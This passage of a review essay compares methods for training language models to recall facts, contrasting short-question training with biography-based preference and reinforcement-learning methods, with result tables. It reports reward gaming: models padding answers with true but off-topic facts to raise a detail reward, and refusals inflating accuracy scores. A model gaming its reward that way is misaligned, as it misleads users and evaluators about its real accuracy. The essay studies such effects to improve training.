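Natural Questions seems especially prone to this, because the people who typed its questions into Google weren't trying to make sure each had only one correct answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that GPT-5.2 got 90.8% on TriviaQA but only 57.0% on Natural Questions. Everyday searches are unlikely to be so much more obscure than trivia, so many of GPT-5.2's errors were probably reasonable answers that didn't match the key. Online training also helped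 most on Natural Questions.

Yang and colleagues' check of their grader supports the same conclusion. Human readers judged about a fifth of the answers it rejected before training to be correct, so some repairs may be changes of wording, and the hardest questions may include many with an unusual or faulty standard answer. The human readers also found a gain only a little over half as large as the grader's. The samples are small, but they suggest that a substantial minority of the measured gain, perhaps close to half, does not come from better recall.

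Conventions can't easily explain all of the improvement. Gains carried over between question sets with different sources and styles, and the human readers also saw an improvement. But a general habit of giving short, definite answers would carry over too. The best test would be to have human readers judge several thousand answers from before and after training, accepting any answer that is true and responsive.

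Answer format can also affect scores on tests of more than recall. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much it contributes to the apparent gains from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar multiple-choice tests. Of the 17 sets of published results it reviewed, 13 took the answer from text the model wrote, so a model could gain points by presenting its choice more clearly.

### Reasoning before the answer

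Yang and colleagues forbade written reasoning so that they could study direct recall. When they asked the untrained models to reason first, accuracy usually rose, but much less than it did with online training. Ma and Hewitt combined reasoning with online training by training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason before answering TriviaQA questions. The model recalled the answers to 45.2% of the test questions without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2%. The same phrase didn't help the model on mathematics, which suggested to Ma and Hewitt that its earlier training had taught it to reason well about problems but less well about its own memory.

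The reward depended mainly on the answer, and nothing rewarded the reasoning directly. An exact match with the standard answer earned 1 point, and an answer that merely contained it earned 0.5. The model lost 0.1 for not marking its answer in the required format. Training ran for 1,240 steps, with eight attempts at each of 32 questions per step.

Ma and Hewitt scored the results in two ways, which separates recall from form. *Exact match* requires the standard answer and nothing else. For *extracted recall*, another model picks out the answer the response commits to, and that answer counts as correct if it contains the standard answer.

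| Question set | Exact match before | Exact match after | Extracted recall before | Extracted recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points but extracted recall rose by only 9.9, so most of the gain in exact match reflects answers in a better form. Form and recall can also move in opposite directions. When Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the trained model's prompt, extracted recall on Natural Questions rose by another 1.6 points while exact match fell by 3.1.

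The gains on the other sets are smaller, and the gain in extracted recall on SimpleQA is not statistically significant. But the model had trained only on TriviaQA, so the 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is good evidence of a more general improvement. Some of the TriviaQA gain may come from memorised facts, because Ma and Hewitt don't describe a filter like Yang and colleagues'. If the overlap were the 4.5% that Yang and colleagues found on TriviaQA, memorisation could add at most about two points, since the model already answered 60% of the questions correctly. But this training set was larger, so the overlap may be too.

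Training on fresh attempts again worked better than training on saved ones. Ma and Hewitt also used SFT on 40,000 of the original model's own successful reasoning texts, which raised extracted recall on TriviaQA to 63.8%, compared with 70.0% for online training. SFT on the standard answers, with a stock phrase in place of reasoning, lowered accuracy to about 26% at best, far below what the original model scored even with its reasoning turned off.

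The model's reasoning shows little about what improved. Its average length on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling", which is correct. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model mentioned Mexico, then Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, before returning to Mexico, the right answer.

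Ma and Hewitt found that in many of the newly correct cases, the right answer appeared earlier in the reasoning. One would expect this if training had made stored answers more probable, as Yang and colleagues found when models answered without reasoning. In the Kipling example, the model had no intermediate steps to improve. Testing the trained model with its reasoning turned off would show how much of the ten-point gain depends on reasoning.

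## Short questions compared with open-ended training tasks

The main alternatives to PKUE train models on open-ended tasks, which ask for free text, usually a biography. These tasks are more like what people ask of a chat assistant than quiz questions are, and one biography contains dozens of facts. Zhang and colleagues compared PKUE with three such methods: FactTune, FLAME and Self-Eval.

### How FactTune scores a biography

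For FactTune, a 2023 method, Tian and colleagues had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They formed all 45 possible pairs from each person's biographies and, in each pair, labeled the biography with the higher truthfulness score as preferred.

To score a biography, FactTune first uses GPT-3.5 to split it into atomic claims. In one version, FActScore then compares each claim with Wikipedia, using a Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking. The biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.

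The other version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a short question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, so if that group has 14 of the 20 answers, the score is 0.7. The biography's score is the average of its claims' scores.

This second version measures how sure the model is of its usual answer, whether or not the claim agrees with that answer. Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with a biography that calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flutist. If that claim were turned into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" and all 20 answers were "the cello", the false claim would get a perfect score.

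Resampling also takes a lot of compute. At about 26 claims per biography, which is typical for Llama-1, the 2,960 training texts would need about 1.5 million short answers, compared with the 192,000 graded in PKUE's smaller run. Most of the effort in this version of FactTune therefore goes into short questions, but the model is never trained on them.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on 59 new people and on questions about 50 new medical conditions.

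| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true, biographies | Share true, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| FactTune, resampling | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

The model made more true claims and fewer false ones when its training preferences came from checks against Wikipedia, but fewer of both when they came from resampling. Human readers confirmed the gain from the Wikipedia version, rating 58.2% of the facts in Llama-1's biographies accurate after SFT alone and 84.6% after FactTune. GPT-4 also found the trained Llama-1 less conversational in 31 of 40 samples, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

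### FLAME and Self-Eval

A biography written with access to retrieved documents should make an even better chosen text. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama-2-7B in *FLAME*. When the model had retrieved documents, 55.4% of the claims in its biographies were true, compared with 39.1% when it wrote from memory. The researchers then trained the model to write from memory, using chosen texts from different sources.

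| Training | Chosen text | Rejected text | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| SFT | From memory | – | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT | With documents | – | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO | From memory, more accurate | From memory, less accurate | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO | With documents | From memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

Training on the most accurate chosen texts produced the least accurate model. It made about 48 claims per biography instead of 36, and the increase was entirely in false claims. Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts. The result also resembles Baichuan1's collapse after training on answers written with the encyclopedia description in view, so style may have contributed.

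FLAME applies the lesson to a general assistant, Llama-2-70B. The model first separates requests that need facts, such as one for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as one for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For factual requests, SFT uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses both pairs ranked by helpfulness and pairs ranked by the share of true claims.

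Ordinary preference training for helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, because the model learned to write longer answers. FLAME reduced false claims to 28.5 and slightly increased true ones. The FLAME model also won 51.2% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained model on AlpacaEval, the English test of helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues added only the factual pairs to ordinary SFT, the model won 40.8%.

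Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), a different group from PKUE's, introduced Self-Eval in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*. They give the model extra training to make its confidence more reliable, then have it judge its own answers using only its own knowledge. They then train it on the judged answers with DPO. They report substantial gains for Llama models on biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of English questions that invite common misconceptions.

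### Saying less to score higher

A score based on the share of true claims can reward a model for leaving things out. Suppose one biography makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, and another makes 10 claims, all true. The scores are 70% and 100%, so training favours the shorter text, although it has four fewer true claims. Many readers would accept that loss to avoid six errors, but a biography consisting of one true sentence would also score 100%.

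In practice, shortening answers doesn't by itself raise the share of claims that are true. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, trained the small model Phi-3-mini to prefer the shortest of its own answers. Its biographies shrank from 85 claims to 11, but the share of true claims stayed at about 43%. To raise that share, a model has to drop false claims more often than true ones, so it needs some ability to tell which claims are doubtful.

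ACPO scores claims without any outside source. The model answers each question 30 times, and a program groups sentences with similar meanings across the answers. A sentence gets a point if enough similar ones appear and loses a point if not. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected answer.

ACPO scores an answer by a total instead of a share, adding a point for each recurring sentence and subtracting one for each isolated sentence, so a more detailed answer can score higher even if it has some isolated sentences. Ten recurring sentences alone score 10 points. Sixteen recurring and four isolated sentences score 12, but fourteen recurring and six isolated sentences score only 8. Without the penalty for isolated sentences, Phi-3 wrote about 100 claims per biography, and only 46.9% were true.

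With the full method, 51.8% of Phi-3's claims were true. Its biographies averaged roughly 35 true claims, compared with 37 before training, while false claims fell from 49 to 32. Llama-3-8B's share of true claims rose only from 55.9% to 58.0%, but it also wrote more claims, 68 instead of 61. ACPO outperformed FactAlign, a method that checks claims against Wikipedia, on biographies with both models. On LongFact, which asks for detailed explanations, ACPO did better than FactAlign with Phi-3 but worse with Llama. ACPO has the same weakness as majority voting on short questions, because a model can repeat the same false sentence in most of its answers.

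Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in 2025, tried to control length and detail directly. For DPO, they took ten answers to each request and chose the pair with the largest difference in accuracy among those whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. For online reinforcement learning, they used this reward:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* ln(1 + *F*) + *μB*

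Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that Google Search results support. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The constants *λ* and *μ* set the weights of detail and the judge's preference.

The extra 1 in the first term avoids division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. On this term, a single true claim scores 0.5, ten true claims out of ten score 0.91, and 14 out of 20 score 0.67. The detail term would need a weight of about 0.78 for the last two answers to score the same overall, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried weights of 0.01 and 0.1.

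Llama-3.1-8B was trained to reason before answering and tested on six sets of open-ended requests. The win rate compares its answers with the untrained model's, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO, pairs of similar length | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
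| Online, share and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, share and preference (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not reduce detail here, but it made the answers less helpful. Adding a reward for detail made them less helpful still, even as both factual measures improved. The model had learned to fill answers with true statements about other subjects. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

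The judge's preference term worked best. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left the detail term out of their main model and still got 23% more supported claims than before training. Matching the lengths of DPO pairs also preserved detail but not quality, as the low win rate shows. No human readers checked these results.

A short question avoids most of this trouble because it fixes the topic and the amount of information in advance. A model asked who wrote *Forrest Gump* can't improve its grade by reciting facts about publishing. It can still give a vague answer or refuse, but a grader can handle both more easily than padding.

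### False claims in the preferred text

The more accurate of two biographies usually still contains errors. Suppose the chosen one has 14 true claims and 6 false ones, and the rejected one has 10 of each. DPO compares the probabilities of the whole texts, so it tends to reinforce the 6 false claims along with the 14 true ones, and to suppress the 10 true claims in the rejected biography. FactTune's results show that the average effect can still be good, because false claims are more common in the rejected texts. But DPO needs many pairs of biographies to separate facts from errors that a single pair of answers to a short question would separate.

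*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an all-or-nothing reward called Binary RAR. A verifier reads the request, the full answer and retrieved documents. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the documents, and 0 if it finds any. An answer with 14 true claims and 6 false ones therefore gets 0 if the documents contradict at least one of the false claims.

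Taken alone, this reward favours brevity even more than one based on the share of correct claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 35% of the time, and one with twenty only 12% of the time. "I don't know" always gets a reward of 1. A separate penalty for departing from its original behaviour limits the model's shift towards short answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty solved the problem.

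Qwen3-8B was trained with online reinforcement learning on real user requests that called for facts. The table compares Binary RAR with a reward based on the share of true claims, and with DPO on pairs of answers similar in length.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, share of true claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
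| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it removed were false. Of the results from these methods, this is the best evidence that a model can learn which of its claims to leave out.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the form of the reward. The share-based version apparently had no term for a judge's preference, which prevented a loss of helpfulness in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments. Binary RAR also has a weakness, because its verifier checks only for contradictions and will pass an invented detail that none of the documents mentions.

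### Claims out of context

Splitting a text into claims can change what they mean. For example, Tian and colleagues turn "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and the claim would score 0.5 even if the model always answered "cello" when asked which instrument he plays. They tell GPT-3.5 to write less ambiguous questions, but the method relies on it doing so for every claim.

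Names cause similar problems when a grader checks claims against documents. If the claim "Smith won the election" is taken from a biography of a little-known John Smith, the grader may check it against a document about a different Smith. Zhang and colleagues cite this kind of confusion as one reason to avoid open-ended training.

More filtering doesn't necessarily help. Lin and colleagues noticed that answers often contain sentences with nothing to check, such as "Of course." They had the model pick out the factual sentences and scored only those. The share of true claims in the trained model's biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the model sorted the sentences badly.

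ACPO and Binary RAR avoid some of the difficulty by splitting answers less. ACPO keeps whole sentences, though a pronoun can still be separated from its referent. Binary RAR doesn't split the answer, so the verifier has the context for every claim.

Short questions can be ambiguous too, as the one about the founding of Soho Bar shows. But a developer can fix a question once and use it for every later answer, while each new biography contains new claims to interpret.

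### PKUE against its rivals

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2 and Baichuan1 with all four methods. They used 24,000 questions for PKUE and 23,200 prompts for FLAME, and they enlarged the prompt sets for FactTune and Self-Eval to make the comparison fair. The table shows the scores for Qwen2, with the AlignBench score multiplied by ten.

| Test | Language | Untrained | FLAME | FactTune | Self-Eval | PKUE |
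|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench, short questions | Chinese | 56.27 | 55.20 | 56.24 | 53.32 | 58.81 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | English | 52.75 | 50.43 | 54.47 | 57.99 | 54.47 |
| HalluQA, misleading questions | Chinese | 46.44 | 50.00 | 50.44 | 50.67 | 49.78 |
| CMMLU, multiple choice | Chinese | 80.85 | 80.12 | 80.12 | 80.25 | 82.15 |
| HaluEval, detecting false answers | English | 52.30 | 51.66 | 50.81 | 49.43 | 54.00 |
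| AlignBench, general skills | Chinese | 66.9 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| **Average change over these six** | | – | −0.02 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +2.22 |
| AlpacaEval, wins against untrained Qwen2 | English | 50.00 | 68.32 | 48.51 | 50.87 | 58.26 |

PKUE was the only method that improved all seven scores. It was also the only one to do so for Baichuan1, where PKUE's average change was +3.90, compared with +0.95 for Self-Eval, +0.92 for FLAME and −0.66 for FactTune. FactTune's average fell mainly because Baichuan1's AlignBench score dropped from 5.03 to 4.29 out of 10.

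The rival methods did best on tasks close to their own training. FLAME, which trains on general instructions, beat PKUE on AlpacaEval by ten points with Qwen2. Self-Eval scored highest on TruthfulQA, but it trains on part of that set, so Zhang and colleagues tested it only on the remaining questions. All three rival methods also beat PKUE on HalluQA with Qwen2, by at most four of its 450 questions.

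They won on biographies too. Zhang and colleagues had each model write about 100 celebrities and measured the share of supported claims.

| Training | Qwen2 | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 40.5% |
| FLAME | 56.2% | 47.3% |
| FactTune | 57.1% | 45.5% |
| Self-Eval | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| PKUE | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| PKUE, full training set | – | 46.3% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues also compared PKUE with two methods that change how the model generates text without changing its parameters. PKUE raised the average score by 4.35. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers of the model, raised it by 0.33. ITI, which shifts the model's internal activations towards true statements, lowered it by 6.78. ITI improved the scores on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, but reduced the HaluEval score from 65.48% to 24.00%, far below random guessing.

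### How much the comparison proves

The team that designed PKUE also ran the competing methods, with settings that the original papers had chosen for other models. Better tuning might have improved those methods' results. Still, the reproduction doesn't look careless, since FactTune added 6.3 points to Qwen2's accuracy on biographies, not far from the 8.3 points that Tian and colleagues got with Llama-2-Chat.

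Language is a bigger concern, because PKUE's training and four of the seven tests are in Chinese, while the original versions of FactTune and FLAME use English prompts. On the three English tests with Qwen2, PKUE led only on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA it tied with FactTune behind Self-Eval, and on AlpacaEval it came second to FLAME. Training with the other methods on Chinese biographies, or with PKUE on English questions, would show how much of PKUE's lead comes from language.

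FactualBench also favours PKUE, which was trained on questions of the same form and from the same source. Without FactualBench, PKUE's average change would be +2.15 on Qwen2 and +2.85 on Baichuan1. The next best method would be Self-Eval, at +0.70 and +1.11, but it has the same kind of advantage on TruthfulQA. Without either test, PKUE's average change is about +2.3 and +2.7, and FLAME's is about +0.8 on each model. PKUE still leads on both models, but by less than when all the tests are included.

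Some of the remaining gains are weak evidence on their own. Qwen2 and Baichuan1 score close to chance on HaluEval, so Qwen2's rise from 52.3% to 54.0% is poor evidence that it got better at spotting falsehoods. The gain on HalluQA is 15 questions. The CMMLU gain is more convincing because the test is large, covers 67 subjects, and has a different format from PKUE's training. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B also improved on HaluEval, where they started well above chance.

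The AlignBench results again cast doubt on whether the gains came from better use of knowledge. Qwen2's score for professional knowledge barely moved, from 6.62 to 6.63 out of 10, while logical reasoning rose by 0.49 and open-ended questions by 0.46. If the training had improved recall, one would expect professional knowledge to rise more than the other two. Baichuan1's results fit that explanation much better, since its largest gain was in professional knowledge, from 5.34 to 5.92. Perhaps PKUE mainly taught Baichuan1 to produce more facts and Qwen2 to write clearer answers.

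All four models are small, with around seven or eight billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. Larger models have usually stored more facts, which could give PKUE more knowledge to draw on. They also tend to write well already, so any benefit from clearer answers might disappear.

### Transfer between short and long answers

PKUE raised the accuracy of all four models' biographies by 2.6 to 3.5 points, although its training data contained no biographies and no English. This is direct evidence that training on short questions can improve accuracy in longer texts. The effect is modest, and the figures don't show whether the models also wrote fewer claims. FActScore normally penalizes biographies with fewer than ten claims, but a model could shorten a longer biography considerably without reaching that threshold.

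Results are mixed on questions that require several facts. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2 and Baichuan1 on HotpotQA, whose questions need information from more than one article. The models answered both from memory and with the articles supplied.

| Condition | Qwen2 before | Qwen2 after | Baichuan1 before | Baichuan1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 39.38% | 41.36% | 23.36% | 27.32% |
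| With articles | 75.72% | 76.76% | 39.05% | 49.78% |

Baichuan1 improved most when it was given the relevant facts, which recall can't explain. The model probably learned to answer the question it was asked, clearly enough for the grader to find the answer. This could also account for part of its improvement when it answered from memory.

Training on open-ended tasks seems to transfer less well to recall on short questions. None of the three comparison methods improved Qwen2's accuracy on FactualBench, and its SimpleQA score hardly changed, from 3.44% to at most 3.47%. FLAME and FactTune raised Baichuan1's FactualBench score by two to three points, while PKUE raised it by nine.

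Binary RAR's results help explain the difference. After training on open requests, Qwen3-8B refused 55.2% of PopQA's short questions when allowed to. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. But when Chen, Asai and colleagues made the model answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, 20.6% compared with 20.2%. The training had taught it when to refuse but had not improved its recall of facts. Yang and colleagues' online training on short questions raised PopQA accuracy by five to eight points, though they used other models and took their training questions from PopQA too.

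Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained on short questions and open-ended tasks together. A correct short answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was below 10%. They also trained on mathematical problems with no solution, which the model should decline. For long answers, they turned TriviaQA questions into open-ended requests and gave 1 point only if every claim was true. They subtracted up to 0.2 points for thin answers and up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive ones.

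The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B when the grader also checked a summary of its reasoning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct | 33.7% | 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 65.9% | 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 70.6% | 13.0% |
| Biographies, claims per answer | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Biographies, share of claims true | 28.7% | 75.7% |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 22.6 | 14.7 |
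| LongFact, share of claims true | 89.9% | 97.3% |

Multiplying the number of claims by accuracy gives about 4.8 true claims per biography before training and 6.1 afterwards, so the biographies became more informative as well as shorter. On LongFact, where the model was already accurate, true claims fell from about 20 per answer to 14. The penalty for answers with little detail evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent this drop.

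The trained model also refused about 30% of the biography requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this caution to the short questions. They may be right, but the long-answer reward could also have caused it, since an answer with no claims contains no false ones. Their scoring counts these refusals as fully correct, which inflates one of their main results. The share of biographies with no false claim rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but most of that 44.2% are refusals.

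Refusing was also easier to learn than answering correctly. In MiMo-7B, the other model they trained, wrong answers to TriviaQA fell sharply during the first 40 steps, while accuracy rose mainly after that. A short training run that mixes the two tasks may therefore make a model more cautious before it improves recall.

### What each task is suited to

Short questions are better when a model has stored a fact but often states something else. They suit assistants that mostly answer direct queries, and they can improve recall before a developer trains for longer texts. They give a model little practice in deciding what to leave out of a long answer, and they may even teach it to guess, given how PKUE treats refusals.

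Open-ended tasks are well suited to training a model to judge which claims it knows well enough to include, since a single biography or medical explanation may contain thirty claims. Binary RAR shows that training can improve this judgment with little loss of true information. However, this training requires a much more elaborate grader with access to documents, and some protection against answers that are accurate but unhelpful.

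A general assistant needs both skills, and Wang and colleagues show that one model can learn them together. The right mix of short questions and open-ended tasks probably depends on the model. Short questions would help more if it recalls little of what it has stored, and open-ended tasks would help more if it recalls well but adds guesses to its answers.
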